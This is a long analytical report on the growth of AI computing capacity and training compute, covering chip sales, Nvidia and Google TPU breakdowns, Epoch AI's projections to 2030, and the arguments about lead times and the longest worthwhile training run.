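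The rate of 2.5 is a better guide to the present. It comes from Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. The 3.3 may also be somewhat too high, because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so their addition that year looks like growth.

Epoch AI expects this effect to be minimal because, it says, these companies made less than 10% of the chips at the start of 2024. But in its January table they account for a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024, partly because the table overcounts Trainium2 chips. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales, which the database covers throughout, grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, while the table's total grew by a factor of 3.4. Some of that gap is real, because Google's sales were growing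 faster than Nvidia's.

The 2.3-fold rate is for Nvidia's installed stock, and Epoch AI calculated it by a different method. It started with a list of known computing clusters, which covered about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It assumed that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips and scaled up the numbers to match the revenue. It also removed chips as they failed, assuming an average life of five years, and measured speed in 16-bit operations. The growth rate has a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5.

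This method gives a stock of about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The sales database shows that Nvidia sold 4.7 million between 2022 and the end of 2024, but buyers had not yet installed all of them, so the two totals agree fairly well.

The stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.4- to 2.7-fold in most years, but only 1.7-fold in 2023, even though sales soared that year. Sales had barely grown during 2022, so the boom started from a low level, and most of the installed computing power at the end of 2023 still came from the A100 and other chips of its generation.

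The older method probably exaggerates that dip. It implies that about 1.7 million chips of the A100's generation came into operation in 2022, but Nvidia sold only about 0.7 million according to the sales database. This is most likely because the older method assumes that chip prices fall by 30% a year, so the same revenue would have bought more A100s. The long-run growth rate depends much less on this assumption, staying between 2.3 and 2.4 for price declines of 10% to 40% a year.

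The stock has grown faster since then. Across all designers, the database records about 7 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock nearly tripled in a year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that year and bring the total to just over 50 million. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports growth of 2.6-fold in a year, which is in line with this.

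Growth in sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

### More chips or more silicon in each chip

Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, AI chip sales grew much faster in computing power than in number of chips. In Epoch AI's January table, designers sold 2.25 million chips in the earlier quarter and 2.70 million in the later one, an increase of 20%. The computing power sold rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million to 3.89 million H100-equivalents, and the average chip went from 0.60 H100-equivalents to 1.44. By the logarithmic method used earlier for training runs, the larger number of chips accounts for 17% of the growth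 in computing power, and more powerful chips account for the rest.

Correcting the error in the Amazon figures changes this only slightly. Epoch AI's later spending estimates imply that Amazon received about 290,000 Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025, about half as many as the January table shows. With the revised figures for both years, the number of chips grew by about 10% and computing power grew 2.8-fold.

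Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, but those chips had almost three times as much total computing power.

| Nvidia's sales | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth | Growth without the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97× | 1.28× |
| Dies | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | 1.80× | 2.40× |
| Spending | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.71× | 1.99× |
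| Rated power | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW | 1.91× | 2.28× |
| H100-equivalents | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.85× | 3.00× |

A die is a single piece of processed silicon. A package is the finished product, which contains memory and one or more dies. Epoch AI's database counts packages, as buyers usually do. An H100 package has one processor die and a Blackwell package has two, so Nvidia sold 1.8 times as many dies in about the same number of packages.

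A Blackwell package has two dies and counts as about 2.5 H100s, so each die equals about 1.26 H100s. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the improvement over the H100 came from putting a second die in the package, and the rest came from making each die faster. The second die makes the package more powerful, but the factory still has to make that die.

The H20 also distorts the comparison. Nvidia made this cut-down version of the H100 for China, where US export rules prevented it from selling its best chips. An H20 has 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. In the third quarter of 2024 it accounted for 26% of Nvidia's packages but 5% of their computing power. The US government restricted its export in April 2025, and by the third quarter sales had almost disappeared. This loss hid a 28% rise over the year in Nvidia's sales of other packages.

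The share of Nvidia's growth that came from "more chips" therefore depends on how chips are counted and whether the H20 is included. With the H20, the share is slightly below zero when counting packages and 56% when counting dies. Without it, the figures rise to 23% and 80%.

Growth in spending falls in between. Nvidia's customers spent about 1.7 times as much as a year earlier, which accounts for about half of the growth in computing power. The average price of a package rose from about $21,700 to $38,300, partly because Blackwell chips cost more and partly because the cheap H20 was no longer being sold. The January table uses an H100 price of $25,000 for both years. Epoch AI's later study of price-performance used $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and at those prices spending grew slightly less than 1.6 times.

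Spending is a poor way to compare chip designers because they sell on different terms. Google pays Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPUv6e, which is nearly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia charges about $15,000 for the same computing power in a Blackwell B200. Some of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, total spending could fall while the computing power sold went up.

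Even the growth in computing power depends on the choice of unit. Nvidia's B200 and the newer B300 have the same 8-bit speed, so each counts as about 2.5 H100s. For its price-performance study, Epoch AI instead multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On that measure, a B300 counts as about 3.8 H100s, presumably because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's computing power would have grown 3.7-fold over the year instead of 2.9-fold.

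The package count also appears flat in Epoch AI's later spending figures, which imply that Nvidia sold about 1.2 million packages in the last quarter of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, while the computing power it sold rose 2.4-fold.

But it was typical only of the switch to Blackwell. In the year before, from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's packages grew 2.7-fold and their computing power grew 2.4-fold. Nvidia was selling far more H100s, and the new H20 lowered the average computing power per chip. Over the two years together, packages grew 2.6-fold and computing power 6.9-fold, so the rise in packages accounts for about half of the growth. Counting dies instead of packages raises that share to about 80%.

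A two-year comparison is more informative because it includes both a year of expanding production and a change of generation. Over two years, Nvidia's growth has come mainly from making more silicon, and a count of packages would miss much of it. The breakdown of training runs in the previous section also counted packages, and its data end before Blackwell. When developers train on Blackwell, the same method will count the gain from each package's second die as an increase in chip speed.

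### Google's TPUs in 2026

Google's chips show that the length of the period compared can also change how much of the growth is attributed to more chips and how much to more powerful ones. Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that the total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Of this growth, 72% came from shipping more chips and 28% from more computing power per chip.

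By contrast, the number of TPUs Google received in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly the same as a year earlier, but their total computing power was 2.5 times as great. In Epoch AI's January table, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with a total computing power of 0.8 million H100-equivalents. The 2026 figure covers only Broadcom's shipments, and the two estimates may divide the year into quarters slightly differently, so a small change in the number of chips would mean little, but the change in computing power is too large for these differences to explain.

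Most of the TPUs in the earlier quarter were the small v6e, which counts as 0.93 H100s. The v7 counts as 2.3. Broadcom has since started shipping the even newer 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. TPU shipments evidently fell during the changeover and then recovered, since Broadcom shipped only about 485,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips also rose 221% in a year, to $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, as Fierce Network reported in *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter. This revenue includes networking chips and processors for customers other than Google, so it doesn't show how much Google's own purchases grew.

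## The view that training compute can keep growing fourfold a year to 2030

Two Epoch AI reports argue that training compute can keep growing at its current pace until 2030. The first, published in August 2024, estimates how large a training run could be by 2030, given limits on electricity, chips, data and time. The second, *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that the growth will probably continue.

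### The claim

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be technically feasible by 2030. The largest runs at the time used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by 4,096. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training, which used about 10,000 times as much as that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

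The claim is that a developer could keep increasing training compute fourfold a year to 2030 if it chose to pay for it. The chips would cost about $200 billion, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend that much. The claim could still be true if investors lost interest and training runs stopped growing once they reached 10²⁸ FLOP, so it is easier to defend than a forecast but less informative.

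For each limit, the researchers gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
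| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The target of 2 × 10²⁹ falls inside the ranges for power, chips and data, so a shortage of any of the three could keep developers from reaching it. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. In its simulation, it assumed that some inputs move together. If chip production grows quickly, for example, power supply probably does too, because both are funded by the same investment boom. Without that assumption, a shortage of at least one input would be more likely.

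Epoch AI regarded most of its estimates as conservative. They leave out training data written by AI models, any power beyond what utilities and analysts were forecasting, and the possibility that AI chips come to make up most of the world's advanced chip production.

### Power

The power estimate starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the work over more months. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

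Few single sites could supply that much power. Large aluminium smelters, among the world's most power-intensive factories, use about 1 GW each. Epoch AI thought a data-centre campus could reach 5 GW by 2030, but a training run there would have to last about 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A developer could get more power by splitting a training run between sites. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. If that grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the most AI capacity had a third of this and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run would get 8 GW. Estimates range from 2 to 45 GW because every number in this calculation is uncertain.

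Distance is a fairly minor problem, because the sites can work separately on their parts of a batch of data and need to combine their results only once per batch. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining the main US data-centre regions. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around it, and combining results would take two trips. That would allow 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than the training run would need.

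The amount of data to send is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch at each site, sharing the updates to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest possible run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and lay more fibre, which would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that this would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

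New power stations would also be affordable. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 supplying the power would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Delays were a bigger problem than cost, because US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Even so, Epoch AI thought a developer could get much more power by ordering gas or solar plants three to five years ahead.

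### Chips

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10²² in six months. A six-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would therefore need 16 million H100-equivalents; Epoch AI puts the figure at "almost 20M". A three-month run of the same size would need about 30 million.

The run would need far fewer physical chips. Epoch AI assumed that chips would get 44% faster each year, so by 2030 each would be as fast as about nine H100s, and 3.4 million would be enough for the three-month run. If prices rose 10% a year from $30,000, those chips would cost about $180 billion, which is the basis for the figure of roughly $200 billion.

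No developer can buy every chip in the world. If one developer could get 20% of them, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for a run of this size. Epoch AI expected several times as many. A simplified version of its calculation goes as follows:

1. Nvidia ships 2 million H100s in 2024, the top of the range of forecasts at the time.
2. The number of dies produced grows 50% a year, and each die gets 44% faster a year. The computing power sold therefore grows 2.16-fold a year, and the total sold from 2024 to 2030 comes to about 380 million H100-equivalents.
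3. One developer has a third of these chips and uses 80% of its share for a single training run, which gives the run about 100 million.
4. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform 9 × 10²⁹ operations in a little over four months.

The last two results match Epoch AI's central estimates. Its full model allowed production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with planned and recent expansion of two scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (joining dies and memory into a finished chip). The simplified calculation gives a total of 180 million H100-equivalents at 30% annual growth and 1.7 billion at 100%.

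Silicon was less of a constraint. Factories make dies on slices of silicon called wafers, and each wafer yields about 28 usable H100 dies. The 2 million H100s of 2024 would take only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expected the industry to produce 10–37 million advanced wafers by 2030, and AI chips to get about 20% of them, or 2–7.4 million. In the simplified calculation, the chips needed would take about 2.3 million wafers. If TSMC used all its advanced wafers for AI chips, training runs of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP might be possible.

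The share of chips available to one run is the weakest part of the estimate. The one-third figure is a guess at Google's share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI used ranges of 10–40% for the share available to a single developer and two to nine months for the length of a run.

The 80% comes from a theoretical argument. Suppose a developer uses as much compute to train each year's models as to run them, and its training compute quadruples every year. In 2030 it would use four units of compute to train new models for every unit running the 2029 models, so training would get 80% of its compute. But this assumes that all training compute goes into one run, leaving none for experiments, which in practice take up most of a developer's research compute.

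### Data

Larger models need more training data. Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, which comes from experiments at DeepMind and recommends about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a dataset of *D* tokens:

**training compute = 6 × (*D* / 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²**

Ten times as much data therefore allows a hundred times as much compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 820 trillion tokens to train a model with 41 trillion parameters.

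The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates, which would allow a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It expected the web to grow by half by 2030, which would raise the limit to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just short of the target. Developers would discard much of this text as poor, but they could train on the good text several times. Epoch AI assumed that discarding text would cut the usable data by a factor of five and that repetition would increase it by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

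Images and video could supply more training data. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The most compact encoding Epoch AI found turns an image into the equivalent of 22 text tokens, and Epoch AI assumed the same for a second of video. Together they would add about 400 trillion tokens. By Epoch AI's own numbers, going from 500 trillion tokens to 900 trillion would allow only about 3.2 times as much compute, though it wrote that runs might be ten times as large as with text alone.

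The range for data is the widest of the four, partly because nobody knows how much text an image is worth. Plausible values ran from 2 tokens to 290. To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch AI supposed that the web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and that both double by 2030. If developers discarded 80% and trained on the rest ten times, they would have the equivalent of more than 20 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI acknowledged that it is far from clear whether so many images and videos would make a model better at reasoning.

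Developers can also use AI models to write training data. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as its current one. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggested that if the current model reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer, its output is about as good as the new model's would be. If the current model has *N* parameters, writing each token this way would take about 20*N* operations. The new model would have √10 times as many parameters, so training it on each token would take about 19*N* operations. Writing the data would therefore roughly double the total compute needed.

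That is a large drawback, but the technique would remove the limit on data. In 2024 nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the largest scale, so Epoch AI left it out of the range.

### The latency wall

Adding chips can speed up a training run only to a certain point. The model has to process one batch of data and update its parameters before it starts the next, and within each batch its layers have to run in order. More chips shorten the arithmetic in each step, but starting a calculation and passing the results between chips still takes a few millionths of a second. A very large run repeats these delays so many times that they could add up to months.

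Epoch AI worked out the limit from the smallest delay upwards:

1. Each multiplication of two tables of numbers takes at least 13.7 microseconds: 4.5 to start it on the chip and 9.2 to combine the results from chips in the same server.
2. Each layer does four of these in a row. Every batch goes through the layer twice, once to make predictions and once to work out the adjustments, so the minimum per layer is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.
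3. Larger models have more layers, and their number grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have almost 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second.
4. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would need 14 quadrillion tokens. In batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, that is about 230 million batches, which would take about nine months.

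Epoch AI generally assumed that runs would last no more than nine months, which sets a limit of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would also have to spread each multiplication over many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Bigger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a "critical batch size", adding data to a batch barely improves the adjustment made at each step, so most of the added compute is wasted. This critical size probably grows with the model. If it grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, the limit on training compute is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

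Latency would hardly matter for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By the same formulas, the model would have about 420 layers and need 14 million batches. Even at 400 microseconds per layer, the delays would add up to only 26 days.

### The 2025 restatement

In September 2025 Epoch AI went from claiming that this growth was feasible to forecasting it. It expected training compute to keep growing fourfold to fivefold a year, so that the largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models at the time. Those figures are consistent only if the leading models used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 had already used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growing from there to 10²⁹ would be a 200-fold increase, or less than threefold a year.

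The argument for the forecast starts from the assumption that a steady trend will continue over a few years unless there is a specific reason for it to stop. Anyone who extended the trend line in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest run in 2024 fairly well. The trend also continued after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which could have made so much computation unnecessary. Epoch AI examined investment, data, chips, power and latency, and found no clear obstacle before 2030. Companies were already building the next generation of clusters, and their spending plans fitted the trend until about 2028.

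Epoch AI named three things that could break the trend. Investors or regulators could turn against AI, supplies of chips or energy could run short, or AI could automate AI research and change how developers make progress. Investment was the largest uncertainty. But developers would not have to commit all the money at once. If their revenue kept tripling each year, they would have evidence that the last expansion had paid off before paying for the next.

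The past trend is weaker evidence of future growth if training runs stop getting longer, because longer runs supplied about a third of past growth. Epoch AI thought this source of growth might be ending, since reports suggested that the largest runs had settled at about two months. A developer that trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Shorter runs also need more power at any one time for the same amount of compute, and expected power demand in 2030 rose from 6 GW to about 10 GW even though the forecast run was half as large as before.

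Total computing power was also growing more slowly than training compute, at 2.3 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI argued that the largest runs could take a larger share of the world's AI chips, since they used only about 2.5% of them. There is room for this, but not much. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the chip stock 2.3-fold, the largest run's share rises from 2.5% to 40% in five years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share would pass 100% in that time.

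Others worried that inference would take chips away from training. Epoch AI replied that developers can trade one for the other, since a model trained with ten times as much compute can often give equally good answers with about a tenth of the inference compute. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the two roughly equal.

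The second report's argument also relied much more on training data written by AI models, which developers were by then using to train reasoning models. Epoch AI cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and how far it extends to other subjects is uncertain.

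### How the assumptions compare with 2026

More than two years after the first report, training runs are roughly on the projected path, but for somewhat different reasons than Epoch AI expected.

| | Assumed in 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | About 10²⁷ FLOP, if on trend | 5 × 10²⁶ known, about 10²⁷ estimated |
| World chip stock | About 16 million H100-equivalents | About 50 million |
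| Leading developer's share of chips | About 33% | 11–15% (end of 2025) |
| Share of its chips used in one run | 80% | About 14% |
| Number format | 8-bit by 2030 | Probably 8-bit already |
| Growth in speed per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.5× a year |

The best public evidence on a 2026 training run concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Lü Qian (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that it was OpenAI's largest training project so far.

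If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in three months at 40% utilisation, or half as many 16-bit operations. The length of the run and the number format are guesses. Huang has also sometimes counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, and if he did so here, the result would halve again. A rough calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, but this is weak support because it depends on an assumption about how much of its capacity a company would use for training.

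A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 would need to multiply its training compute by about 3.7 each year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, or by 3.1 to reach 10²⁹. OpenAI's next increase may be large enough to keep up with that growth. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in three months if they are all Blackwells and work on one model.

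Chip supply has been much larger than Epoch AI assumed. The simplified calculation above gives 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, while the actual total will be about 50 million if sales have kept growing at their recent rate. Part of the gap is because the calculation's starting stock includes only H100s, not chips from Google and others. But the computing power sold has also grown faster, by about 2.5 times a year compared with the assumed 2.16.

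Power has also become available sooner. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in North America had a total capacity of 3 GW at the end of 2023. Two years later, OpenAI alone was using 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI. Companies can now build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years.

*My picture of the present in AI* describes 8-bit numbers as the likely standard for pretraining at the largest developers. Epoch AI's forecast had counted on the switch to 8-bit to double speed by 2030, so developers that have already switched got that gain early but cannot get it again.

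Data may be a tighter limit than the 2024 estimate suggests, because developers increasingly use sparse models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models do less arithmetic per token, so they process more data with the same compute. Epoch AI noted that they might use up the available data at a tenth of the compute or less, but set the problem aside because researchers understood it poorly. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, projects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which is on trend, but with 4.5 times less data than would be ideal. Data written by AI models would have to fill the gap, or the extra compute would bring less improvement.

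Developers have been much less willing or able to concentrate chips on one run than Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI, the largest user among AI developers, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11–15% of those in operation, according to Epoch AI. Astra's 250,000 would be about 14% of OpenAI's chips and 2% of the world's. Epoch AI thought one run could use 26% of the world's chips. Astra's true shares were probably lower, because both totals had grown by the time OpenAI trained it.

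The abundance of chips makes up for much of this. If the world's stock reaches 380 million H100-equivalents by 2030, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 4% of it for six months or 8% for three. The stock would have to grow only 1.7-fold a year to reach that size, well below its recent pace. OpenAI's share of the stock also rose in 2025, when its computing power quadrupled while the world's nearly tripled.

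But for a developer with 11–15% of the world's chips, such a run would take up between a quarter and three quarters of its chips. Early in 2025, OpenAI could have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by using about half of its GPUs for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed those chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

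## The view that growth will slow before 2030

People who expect training compute to grow more slowly before 2030 give three main reasons: bigger clusters take longer to plan and build, training runs cannot keep getting longer, and companies cannot keep multiplying their spending. Members of the US Congress have also proposed laws that would let the government slow AI development.

### Lead times

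In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly because each expansion takes longer than the one before. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a cluster a thousand times as large would cost around $10 trillion. Few investors would risk that much at once. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how much the new models earn, and then decide about the next one. The time from planning a new model to releasing it limits how often they can make that decision.

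Lead times grow because a developer with more money to spend needs things that take longer to get.

| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
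| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025. If that amount kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as it was then, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

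A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each such increase adds about four months to the next lead time. If the first increase takes 12 months, the next four take 16, 20, 24 and 28, and OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in a little over nine years. In mid-2030 it has about $230 billion of computing instead of $770 billion, and growth has fallen from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.5-fold. Chips keep getting cheaper, so OpenAI's computing power still roughly doubles each year.

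The size of the delay is very uncertain. Epoch AI thought lead times might lengthen by only four months for each tenfold increase, in which case the same calculation gives early 2032. The forecast is also for a company's total computing power, and Epoch AI expected that developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

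Colossus itself is the obvious counterexample, since xAI built it in 122 days. Epoch AI treated it as an exception, but other companies have since built much larger sites quickly. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the largest site's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, although with only ten data points the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

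Cottier expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would be a mild slowdown, since the fitted line would reach about 5.3 million by then. In 2025, Epoch AI used Hyperion as an example of a slow project, expected in late 2029 or 2030.

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming for 12 months at Colossus 2. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wide range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. These figures understate the full lead time. Epoch AI starts counting when it sees land clearing or construction, or finds a permit for it, so it leaves out earlier planning and fundraising, and it stops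 before anyone has trained a model there.

The argument's weakest part is its assumption that investors wait for results. Epoch AI's data on Hyperion begin in December 2024. Prometheus, the Meta site that held the record in May 2026, had no chips running until ten months after that date. Companies also open large sites in stages. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 690,000 nine months later, and Epoch AI expects 1.7 million in 2028. Anthropic can train models in the first buildings while Amazon builds the rest.

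Longer lead times have therefore done little to slow growth so far, because companies start the next project before the last one has paid off. But if investors become cautious and wait for results, lead times of two or three years would slow growth a great deal. Data-centre records also don't cover the longest lead time in the table, which is for new chip factories.

### The limit on run length

About a third of past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. A simple model gives an estimate of how long a run can last before a rival that starts later overtakes it.

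Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget who must finish a model by a deadline *T* and can choose the starting date *S*. Starting earlier leaves more time for training. Starting later means that each dollar buys faster chips. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g*, the compute per dollar is proportional to

**e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)**

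Waiting another day makes the chips slightly better but shortens the run by a day. A day is a smaller share of a longer run. The gain and the loss balance when the run's length, *T* − *S*, equals 1/*g*, so any run longer than that should have started later. Sevilla and colleagues used *g* = 0.281, or an improvement of 32% a year, which gives a limit of 3.6 years.

Other things improve while the developer waits, and they shorten the limit.

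| What improves with waiting | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Algorithms matter because a developer usually has to choose a training method at the start of a run. Bigger budgets matter less if the developer can add chips during the run, because it can start now and buy more chips as money arrives.

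The estimates in the table assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's later analysis uses yearly improvement factors of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for chips. These correspond to continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the limit on training time is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as September 2029.

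A run can exceed this limit somewhat without losing much. At those rates, the best competitor to a 12-month run starts 3.4 months later and trains for 8.6 months. Its chips and algorithms are 1.49 times as productive, so it ends up only about 6% ahead. A two-year run does much worse, because a competitor that waits 15 months gets more than twice as much out of its money. One-year runs are therefore plausible if a developer has some other reason for them, but two-year runs are implausible unless progress slows.

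Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast training compute would grow if training runs stopped getting longer. For 19 frontier language models, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each model's training hardware would have supplied in exactly one year. This grew 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), compared with 4.8-fold for actual training compute. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year. That roughly matches the combined growth in chip numbers and chip speed implied by the earlier breakdown, and it is probably the safer lower estimate.

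Starting from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, training compute would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 if it grew 4.8-fold a year, 1 × 10²⁹ if it grew 3.2-fold, and 3 × 10²⁸ if it grew 2.4-fold. With fixed run lengths, it could therefore still reach the 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI forecast in 2025, but only if it grew 3.2-fold a year.

If the largest runs have already settled at two or three months, longer runs have stopped adding to compute growth well before the theoretical limit. Developers could then nearly triple training compute without any more chips by extending runs from three months to 8.6, but only once.

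*The longest training run* is less convincing as an account of how developers behave. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 post from a research programme run by Epoch AI and a Harvard student group, examined 95 training runs. The chips used were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the speed per dollar, and runs on better chips were not consistently shorter. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually doesn't get the developer better chips. Chips also remain useful after the run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the formula assumes.

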